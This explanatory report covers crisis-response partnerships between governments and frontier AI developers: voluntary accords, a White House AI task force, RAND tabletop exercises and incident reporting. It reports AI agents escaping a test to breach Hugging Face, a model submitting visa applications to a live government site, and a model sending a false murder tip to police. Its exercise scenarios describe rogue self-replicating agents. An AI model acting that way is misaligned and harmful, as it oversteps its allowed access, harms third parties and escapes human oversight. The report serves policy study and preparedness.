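# Partnership between governments and frontier AI developers for crisis response

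## What the partnership is for and who takes part

Partnerships between governments and frontier AI developers for crisis response are standing arrangements for sharing information, checking it and acting on it when an advanced AI model causes serious harm or seems about to. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They know far more about those models than any government does, while governments have intelligence services, legal powers of compulsion and working links with allied states that no company can acquire. Cyber defence and aviation have had similar arrangements for decades. Those in frontier AI are new and mostly voluntary, and the United States, where most of the companies are based, is still developing its own at the end of 2026.

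### What counts as a crisis

There is no agreed line between an AI incident and an AI crisis. A workable floor comes from Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, who grade scenarios at three levels of severity: systemic or national harm, global catastrophe, and a threat to human existence. On that scale a frontier AI crisis begins where a frontier model causes or threatens harm to a whole country or to a system the country runs on. It is also an event that the developer cannot contain alone, since otherwise the developer would need no partner. Four kinds of event fit most readily:

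- A large AI-enabled cyberattack, in which people or AI agents use a model to break into banks, power grids, emergency services or the like.
- A model acting outside its developer's control, which in the extreme case described in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) acquires resources on its own in order to copy itself and gain power.
- Stolen model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let the thief run the model elsewhere and strip out its safeguards.
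- A sudden dangerous capability, where a model turns out to be able to do something hazardous, such as help build a biological weapon, before anyone has a defence ready.

One event can lead to another. A thief with stolen weights can mount the cyberattack, which can then set off a panic in financial markets. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect chains of this kind. They also list crises that nobody causes deliberately, such as a simultaneous failure at the main AI providers that takes down the banks and hospitals relying on them. Mengesha and colleagues include the use of AI to concentrate power, which is awkward for any partnership because the government or the developer could be the one doing it.

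The closest thing so far to a live test of such a partnership began in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic judged the hacking ability of its Mythos 5 model too dangerous for general release and gave controlled access to cyber defenders. On June 12 the US government forced the company to take down Mythos and Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. Anthropic objected that the government was reacting to a narrow jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards). It restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, calls the episode a "pickup game" because the two sides had no shared set of facts and made up the rules as they went. It is debatable whether the episode was a crisis, because the two sides never agreed on how dangerous the model was.

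### Who holds what

Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Mengesha and colleagues use this example to ask who would detect the escape, which agency would be responsible for responding, and what legal powers could stop it. The developer has the model, the logs of what it did, and engineers who can tell an escape from a fault in the test set-up. The cloud company can switch off the machines but may not know what its customer is running on them. If the model starts breaking into hospitals or power companies, the operators of those systems see the damage first and know which equipment they can safely disconnect. A government may have intelligence on whether a foreign service was involved. It can also compel a shutdown where the law allows, and contact the authorities in the country where the rented computers are located.

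The imbalance is greatest in technical knowledge. Frontier AI is largely opaque to governments, unlike technologies they funded and helped to develop. CSET's *Beyond corporate promises* describes the critical information about its capabilities as siloed in private companies, and Wilkinson and colleagues write that companies also hold most of the relevant data on AI failures. The failure data matters more directly in a crisis, because a government can roughly test a released model itself but cannot reconstruct an incident inside a company's test environment.

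Infrastructure operators also hold evidence, but may withhold it for fear of legal consequences. The White House task force on AI discussed in November 2026 how to get them to disclose attacks and weaknesses without that fear, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The victim of a frontier model may well be another technology company. The same report says that an OpenAI agent escaped from a test in the summer of 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform.

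### What "two-way" and "scalable" mean

In a two-way partnership, developers inform government, and government gives developers information and help they can use. Hersman explains that a company trying to stop its model from assisting a weapons programme has to guess what such programmes look for, unless someone with access to secret intelligence tells it. Intelligence agencies also cannot see how hostile users interact with the models unless the companies report it. She finds no channel in the United States that carries such classified information both ways.

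A scalable partnership keeps working as models, companies, incidents and partner countries multiply, without relying on a few personal contacts. Such contacts stop being enough when the official who has them changes jobs, when three incidents happen in one night, or when the model comes from a company where nobody has a contact. Relying on them is still very tempting while the field is small, because an official can easily keep a phone number for each of the roughly five frontier labs that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts in the United States.

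Most of the machinery of a partnership follows from these two properties:

- Developers need a known place to send an incident report, which is a notice that a model caused harm, acted outside its task, or fell victim to theft or misuse. They also need to know what to put in it and how soon to send it.
- Government needs a way to send warnings back to company staff who have permission to read them.
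- Someone other than the developer has to be able to test what the developer claims about its model, because a company under pressure has every reason to describe its own incident kindly.
- Companies need legal protection for what they share, or their lawyers will advise them to share little.
- Officials and companies have to settle in advance who may decide to shut a model down, since information by itself stops nothing.
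- Allied governments need a share of the information, because the same model serves customers in their countries.

Existing institutions supply these parts better for some emergencies than for others. In the pilot ratings by Mengesha and colleagues, responses to cyber and biological emergencies could draw partly on systems that governments already have, while responses to loss of control over AI could not. The ratings cover only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each rated at most twice, and the team treats the results as tentative. The pattern is still plausible, because states have dealt with hackers and epidemics before but never with an escaped AI model.

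### The public bodies

CAISSI, a small division of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models, does the technical work for the US government. AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives its full name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The name matches an executive order of September 29, 2026, in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Before that, the centre was called CAISI. In May 2026, when it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, CAISI described its role as the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI.

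Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), does similar work with far more money. Neither body has direct regulatory powers, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that UK AISI appears to have more influence at home because it works closely with other agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. The article notes that in the United States, neither federal officials nor the companies are legally required to listen to the centre's testers, who had little say in the decision to take down Mythos.

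The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a stronger legal basis because it supervises the most powerful general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. CGTN (2026) contrasts the Act's binding duties on safety testing and incident reporting with the executive order Trump signed in June 2026, under which American developers share models with the government voluntarily.

On October 4, 2026, Trump added a political body, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission (the consumer protection and competition regulator); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

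The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported that this started a 120-day period, which ends in mid-February 2027. The members commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. They also set up three committees. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists these as reporting and response under Michael, critical infrastructure under Kupor, and law enforcement and responsibility under Ferguson.

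Michael's committee matters most for crisis response because its job includes working out how labs will warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. In the week of the meeting, the Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Yet the meeting did not take up any new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, so no new federal duty backed the demand for speed. Ferguson, one of the leaders, is a law enforcement chief, which could discourage companies from reporting their own problems early. The warning system also has to outlast the 120-day task force, so a permanent office will have to take it over.

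### The White House Accord

The Force grew out of a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Nvidia takes part as the leading maker of AI chips. Microsoft and Amazon, which run two of the largest cloud businesses, did not sign.

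The signatories accepted four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out one by one. Each company is to have:

1. internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, watch for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical abilities, and keep the models from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets faults repaired;
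3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees to it that the company fixes what they reveal.

All this reporting goes to more senior people within the company. None of the four layers requires a developer to tell the government anything, so the Accord is more a form of self-regulation than a partnership. Michael's committee still has to build the link to government. The government also does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a test method, so two companies could pass very different audits.

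The Accord carries no penalties. It also creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* noted. Trump called it "morally binding". Clayton has said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would handle enforcement against any AI wrongdoing. The text leaves open whether the four layers will later become law. Critics interviewed in AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* doubted that self-policing could withstand competition between the labs. AP also observed that the companies were already doing some of what it calls for or had promised to before.

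On December 3, 2026, the companies and the administration set deadlines for the commitments, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By December 31, 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance. The deadlines make the Accord easier to check from outside, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but they do not change the consequences for a company that has not.

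### Partnership, regulation and nationalisation

In a partnership, companies keep ownership and the final decision, and they cooperate because they have agreed to. Under regulation, companies keep ownership but have legal duties, and officials can punish a breach or, in stricter versions, stop a release. Nationalisation transfers ownership to the state. These arrangements overlap in practice. The government used export controls to take Mythos down, in a system that was otherwise voluntary, and a partnership can also rest on legal duties, such as a duty to report incidents. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) uses "public-private partnership" in a more ambitious sense, to mean a US-led project with allies to develop frontier AI jointly.

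The Trump administration prefers voluntary cooperation, chiefly because it fears that the United States would lose its lead over China under strict rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added in an interview, cited in Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*, that the labs themselves must accept responsibility. Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, a defence software company whose business depends on working with governments, argues that the United States and its allies need partnership to stay dominant.

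Some of the companies that regulation would bind now support it. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that decisions about frontier risks belong to representative government and not to private companies acting alone, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for a regulatory framework. In Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026), Karp accuses them of wanting to shift their legal liabilities and shore up their finances, though such self-interest would not make the argument wrong. Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would cover much of the same ground as the Accord, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Others want more, including the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group that wants government to have the power to block dangerous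 releases, and an opinion article, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, which argues for licensing because the law has to act before a catastrophe that compensation could not remedy.

A RAND study of how to secure frontier models notes that competitors may not keep voluntary promises, while strict rules can slow innovation and shut out small firms. A law would not remove the need for partnership. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed federal framework that would require CAISSI to evaluate models before release. CAISSI could not block a model, and developers could release it if CAISSI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that CAISSI had the staff and tools to complete evaluations on time.

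Nationalisation has the fewest advocates, though they are no longer hard to find. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. Italy's Five Star Movement has called for state-run AI. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a milder measure, a 50 per cent levy on AI companies payable in shares. He wanted to spread the wealth because the models draw on everyone's cultural work. Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* reports that Trump has shown interest in the idea. Adam Thierer opposes such proposals in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where he describes them as the same demand for central control that every major technological revolution provokes.

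State ownership of an AI developer would let the government combine the company's knowledge with its own powers in a crisis. It would also weaken outside scrutiny, because the government would be examining its own product. Even a small stake creates some of this conflict of interest. Kalash, in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, favours limited public shareholdings but warns against a state that is shareholder, customer and regulator at once, and wants a separate fund with few voting rights to hold the shares. Without that separation, a government that learned of a serious incident at a lab would have a financial reason to keep it quiet.

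## What crisis exercises found governments lacked

Governments have had very few AI crises to learn from, so much of the evidence on what they would need comes from tabletop exercises, in which people talk through how they would handle an invented emergency. RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs a long series of them. In autumn 2025, Rich Girven of the RAND team counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number in the hundreds.

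### How a "Day After" exercise works

A "Day After" exercise lasts two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president in an emergency. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

The exercise is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about an unfolding crisis. They ask questions, discuss options drawn up by their fictional staffs, and agree on advice for the president. In the second turn, the story moves forward, usually for the worse, and the players repeat these steps. At the end they review their first answers, and some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

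Notetakers record the issues the players' decisions depended on, the capabilities they lacked, and the plans, which RAND calls playbooks, that they wished they had ready. They also note needs that the discussion only implied. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs and publish a report.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at every intellectual task) are too uncertain for the US government to deal with mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises instead, so they designed their exercise to find out what a government should have prepared before one starts.

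### A cyberattack that nobody can attribute

Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Fifty people took part, between 11 and 14 in each run. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Everyone in the fourth group came from government, while the third group's 12 players included only one current or former official and nine junior analysts.

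The players first learn of a massive cyberattack on American computer-controlled machines, including driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks are arriving from around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, investigators establish that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through digital systems worldwide and have started to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown.

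In every run, the discussion centred on attribution, meaning who or what was behind the attack. If China was responsible, players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the culprit was a rogue AI agent, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so acting on a wrong first guess could have provoked the country whose help it needed a week later.

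Players in the exercises wanted a team that could quickly analyse AI-enabled attacks. It would examine the model, judge how dangerous it was, trace its owner, tell an accident from a deliberate attack and work out countermeasures. Players also wanted to capture copies of the model for study. They were unsure where to base this team. Some favoured a unit inside government, and others a rapid partnership with AI companies, because most of the people with the right skills work there. Even a strong government unit would depend on infrastructure operators for evidence, since the traces of the attack would be on their networks.

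Players in all four runs also wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect critical infrastructure, but doubted that the government could do either well. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable, or whether anyone could switch off the riskiest ones and leave the rest running. For infrastructure, they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which was a starting point but lacked the detail they wanted on what to disconnect first. They expected their emergency measures to do serious economic and social damage, but had no estimate of how much.

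A targeted shutdown requires the cooperation of the companies that make, sell and operate the machines, some of which are abroad. These companies include carmakers, robot manufacturers and utilities, and few are frontier developers, so contacts at the leading AI labs would not be enough. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines in case an attacker had already compromised the software. Two groups discussed security and civil rights objections and questioned whether the government could work with so many manufacturers. Deciding who has the authority to order a shutdown is a separate problem of emergency powers.

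By the second turn, the groups in all four runs were recommending large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Trusted communications came up in only one run, where players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the telecommunications network by then, so the government would need another way to reach its partners. The other groups' plans had the same weakness.

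Players found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame: strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. In every run, some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI, and they wanted plans for developing such defences while under attack. That is a reason to be careful with broad shutdowns, which could cut off the developers whose tools the defenders need. Many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible once rogue agents had spread as far as they had in the second turn.

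### Knowing what domestic companies can do

Players in RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario lacked information about American AI models as well as Chinese ones. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions held in 2025 with RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior national security officials. In the scenario, US intelligence learns that China has built LING MAO, a fictional AI system that finds and repairs software flaws. American spies start to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks as the flaws they relied on disappear. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers crippling disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points to China but is inconclusive, and an AI system that has escaped its operators or a third party taking advantage of the confusion could be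 responsible instead.

Many players wanted to escalate. They proposed sabotaging the Chinese system or using the remaining access before it vanished, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, but they had no reliable intelligence on what the Chinese system could do or how far comparable American models had progressed. Information about American models should be much easier to get, because the government can ask the developers instead of spying. It also matters to the decision to escalate, because there would be less reason to take risks out of fear of falling behind if an American model could already do what LING MAO did.

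An official who asks a company about its own model still has to decide whether to believe the reply. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, gave players this problem in six runs of an exercise. In the scenario, China launches a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks for direct government support. The players, who had to judge this claim, wanted the government to be able to understand frontier AI for itself and to have a framework for dealing with the companies. They also discussed government help for the labs, including access to sensitive or even classified data. That help was meant to speed up American AI, so it would need different rules from a channel for emergency warnings.

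Similar requests appear in RAND's reports on quite different crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) draws on 26 games, mostly about job losses and the power of large AI firms. It recommends that government evaluate frontier systems independently instead of relying on the labs' own reports, and that it develop playbooks for dealing with dominant AI firms, ranging from routine information-sharing to emergency intervention.

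RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) covers seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI and then physically attacks AI infrastructure. The report calls for partnerships with developers before a crisis. But players concluded that hostile propaganda worked because its targets already distrusted both the government and the AI firms, a problem that a partnership would not solve. A joint statement from the government and the firms might therefore reassure few people.

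### FlowGPT and the government that paid for it

In Europe, RAND tested a situation in which the government has a stake in the developer. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with UK AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members over two turns, again using the Day After method.

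The crisis concerns FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model whose developer has public backing and state funding. Criminals are using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competing model appears with equal capabilities and few safeguards. It is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines.

The officials had trouble deciding whether they were in a crisis. The 26 deaths in Robot Insurgency had made that obvious, but criminal misuse of a model can grow for weeks without any single event that clearly calls for the cabinet. Without agreed escalation thresholds, players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They wanted clear triggers, set beforehand, for when an AI incident becomes a national emergency. Shamir and colleagues do not propose a specific number of victims or amount of damage as a trigger, and a useful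 one may be hard to define for harm that spreads gradually.

They also had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT themselves. They relied on risk assessments that the developer volunteered and that might be biased in its favour, and they could not be confident about how serious the danger was. They asked for the independent technical capacity that government testing bodies are meant to provide. They also wanted developers to share information in a structured way, so that the company would not choose what the government learned.

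State backing made it harder for ministers to act against FlowGPT's developer, because they would have to admit a failure of governance and accept the political and economic damage of acting against a strategic asset. But the officials also saw public money as leverage, because a government can use funding and procurement to obtain more information. That leverage is probably greatest before the contract is signed, because threatening to withdraw the money during a crisis would endanger the company that ministers want to protect.

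The open-weight rival removed even this leverage. A developer that hosts its own model can block an account, add a safeguard or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The rival's maker may also have no relationship with the government concerned. A good partnership with FlowGPT's developer would still give officials access to people who understand how such models work, but it would not stop the attacks.

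Much of the burden then falls on defence. Proposals included simulated attacks to find weak points in critical infrastructure, but national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their systems were and could not tell which to protect first. Players found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings or silence. They also saw that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, and debated whether to share threat intelligence widely or only with a few trusted allies.

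### Ranking what to build first

A government has to choose among the many things that players in an exercise can ask for. In an August 2026 paper, Mengesha and colleagues offer a method for choosing that does not require predicting which crisis will come. They point to the British government, which ranked pandemic influenza as its top risk from 2008 to 2020 and then faced COVID-19. In preparing for influenza, it had not anticipated a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

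The method starts with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyber threats. For each class, the team picks three either-or features, such as whether somebody intends the outcome, and looks for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations. The team then lists government capabilities, each of which is an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model.

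Every capability receives five ratings in every scenario. Three are yes or no: whether the scenario calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The other two use a three-point scale to rate how effective the capability would be and how much harm its use would cause.

The ranking depends on a decision rule, which sets the conditions that a capability has to meet. Its score is the share of scenarios in which it meets them, and every scenario counts equally, however likely it seems. The team compares five rules:

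- **No-regret:** the capability helps at least partly and does no severe harm.
- **Decisive-only:** it changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm.
- **Do-no-harm:** it helps at least partly and costs only money and effort.
- **Load-bearing:** it helps at least partly and nothing can replace it.
- **Worst-case:** it meets the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human existence.

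The paper ranks two forms of coordination at or near the top under almost every rule: institutional mobilisation, which means getting the responsible bodies to act, and international joint action. This is probably because nearly every emergency needs someone to take charge and bring others in, and doing so rarely hurts anyone. Containing a deployed model helps only when that model is the source of the trouble. A government could therefore start on coordination before its ministers agree on which AI risk worries them most.

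The ranking changes greatly when only decisive capabilities are counted. Institutional mobilisation is decisive in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model is decisive in 32 per cent, the highest share of any capability rated. Coordination therefore helps in almost every scenario but is seldom enough to end a crisis. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, and a government that could only coordinate would probably fail in them.

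One of the paper's rating conventions may also inflate the rating for coordination. Raters assume that whatever acts on a capability's output is already in place. For a coordinating body, this means assuming that there are competent people to contain the model and repair the damage. The convention makes sense for judging one capability at a time, but a government could wrongly conclude from the result that setting up a committee is enough.

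Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check which working relationships they already have with labs, the companies that deploy the models, vendors and allied regulators. Both steps are inexpensive and seem sensible even if the ranking changes. It could well change, since the ratings are only a pilot and the team assigned them itself.

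### How far to trust the exercises

This evidence records difficulties that players ran into and remedies they asked for, but it doesn't show that a partnership works. The difficulties deserve more trust than the remedies because they were observed, if only in a game. Officials in three countries spent a crisis meeting debating whether they were in a crisis. The thresholds they asked for are a reasonable guess at a remedy, but nobody ran the meeting again with thresholds in place to see whether it went faster.

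The players were also few and not randomly chosen. For Robot Insurgency, RAND invited officials whose offices dealt with AI policy or might be affected by AGI, others who had shown an interest in AI, and people recommended by its experts and earlier invitees. Such a group may be quicker than most to conclude that the government needs more AI expertise. The players did not have to pay for anything they asked for, and "in all exercises" in the RAND report can mean that the subject came up in each of the four exercises, whether or not most of the 50 people agreed.

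RAND recruited participants for its Robot Insurgency exercise from government, think tanks and universities, but not from AI companies. The exercise's findings on cooperation with AI companies therefore reflect what officials and analysts hope companies would do. A company's lawyers might have asked who would be liable for a mistaken shutdown, or what the government would do with the logs.

The US government held its first joint exercise with industry on AI security incidents in June 2024, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. More than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies met for four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia and practised sharing information about an attack on an AI-enabled system. The US Army has since played a cyber defence wargame with senior technology executives, Breaking Defense reported. The AI companies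 also rehearse on their own. According to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* (2026), executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms are privately discussing scenarios such as a swarm of agents escaping from an internal test. If governments and companies mostly practise separately, each side's plan will rely on untested assumptions about the other.

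The researchers' choice of scenario also affects what players say they need. Smith and colleagues say they chose to emphasise loss of control, and players who face a rogue AI will naturally want people who can analyse one. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), 119 participants in ten exercises dealt with an AI-generated virus, and their highest priority was biological surveillance and early warning. Mengesha and colleagues give an older example of the same bias. Of the 15 scenarios behind a US list of emergency capabilities, 12 were about terrorism, which skewed the list towards that threat.

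RAND also writes both turns in advance, so even a wise decision in the first turn cannot prevent the events of the second. Other designs include an opponent that reacts. In *Red Kraken*, an exercise that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) held with members of Congress in July 2026, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and past cyber operations played the Chinese government.

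Requests that recur across very different scenarios deserve more weight. The need to check a developer's claims independently came up in the European exercises, in Two Moonshots and in the economic games, so it does not depend on any one scenario. But RAND was involved in all of these and used the same basic method, so they are not fully independent. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* and the economic report each cover 26 games, but the totals cannot simply be added because both include the Business and Civil Society scenario over overlapping periods and may count some of the same sessions. Better support comes from the Mythos dispute of June 2026, when a real government and developer could not agree on how dangerous a model was.

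A proper test would give a capability to some groups but not others and compare how they did. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues for more experimental wargames of this general kind, to provide evidence about how people behave under pressure. Smith and colleagues plan a step towards such a test. In future runs of Robot Insurgency, they may let players analyse and attribute the attack quickly. If those groups still could not agree on a response, faster analysis would seem less valuable than the first 50 players believed.

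## How developers report incidents to government

The officials in RAND's European exercises wanted structured reports from developers, so that companies would not choose what the government learned. In the United States, companies still mostly decide what to report. CNA explained in September 2026 that no federal law generally requires an AI developer to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. California and the EU have reporting laws, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. On October 9, 2026, the Super Intelligence Force declared reporting compulsory for every AI company, but it cited no law and named no penalty.

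### Who disclosed the Hugging Face breach

On July 16, 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed a serious breach and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack from start to finish. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased. The agents had escaped an internal test of hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face without being told to.

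The victim disclosed the breach publicly first, and OpenAI explained the cause five days later, though no law clearly required it to explain anything. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the breach with the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois and found that arguably none of them covered it. Only California's was in force at the time. Even a mandatory report would have contained little more than the date and a brief summary.

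OpenAI's voluntary account left out much of what an official would want to know. Arnold and Llerena list the open questions, including how OpenAI detected the breach, how long detection took, how soon the company alerted those affected, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it.

### How late the visa report came

During testing, an Anthropic model told to fill out a practice government form instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's live website, one in May 2026 and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered the problem in late September and told the State Department on October 8, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The department had processed none of the applications, and an official said that its systems were never compromised.

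On October 9, Anthropic gave the Force details of this and other incidents and published a report on them. The report did not include the name of the agency that had received the forms. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) notes that the number of applications came from the State Department.

Anthropic disclosed another case at the same time, in which one of its models sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on July 18. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police nine days after that, on October 7.

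### From detection to lessons for others

Most of the delay in the visa case came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the case. The company found most of its October cases by reviewing transcripts, the records of what a model did in a test. Anthropic began the review on July 23 with tests of hacking ability, in which the models were supposed to have no internet access. It later extended the review to other tests, including some that gave models internet access on purpose. The 19 August applications went out during the review.

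Searching old transcripts is slow. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one of the four hacking-test incidents dated from January and was not found until August. Legal deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, so they don't shorten the delay before discovery. Same-day notice after discovery would have brought the visa report forward by only a couple of weeks.

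Once someone finds a suspicious transcript, the company has to judge how serious it is. Anthropic first looked for incidents as severe as the hacking cases it had reported in the summer, found none, and then looked for less severe ones. This order is sensible for an investigator, but victims of less severe incidents wait longest. People outside the company may also judge severity differently. Anthropic concluded that the model behind the murder tip had "only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone. The Philadelphia police, who had received a false statement in a murder case, called the delay unacceptable.

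Companies also set their own standards for these judgements. In September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, along with six new incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Developers with different frameworks can rank the same event differently.

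The company's lawyers then decide whether the law requires a report. The answer may depend on whether the model was deceptive or whether the event points to a larger danger, and finding out often takes an investigation. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law should not require this information before a report, because the purpose of a report is to produce it. A cautious company can report anyway, as Anthropic did with the visa forms, but a less cautious one can put off reporting indefinitely because it is not yet certain.

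Anthropic also improvised its choice of whom to notify. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the company briefed the White House on the cases that involved federal, state and local agencies and notified each agency separately. The Force had existed for only five days. Anthropic is a large company with contacts in Washington, but a smaller developer might not know whom to call. With separate notices, a visa official and a police department each see one odd submission, and only the developer sees that they are related.

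Speed matters more than completeness in the first notice. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a full report would hinder containment of an incident, lawmakers could ask for a simple notice first and the details later. Anthropic has shown that it can move quickly, identifying three hacking-test incidents on July 24 and notifying the affected organisations on July 27. News of a less serious event took three times as long after discovery to reach the Philadelphia police.

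Officials would learn from the follow-up report what caused the incident and whether it could happen again. For that they need the logs, the model's instructions and details of the test environment. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to have investigative powers, because no form can cover every question. The Force's statement demanded "full transparency" from Anthropic but set no date for a second report. It also did not list what the report should contain, so a company can satisfy the demand with a blog post.

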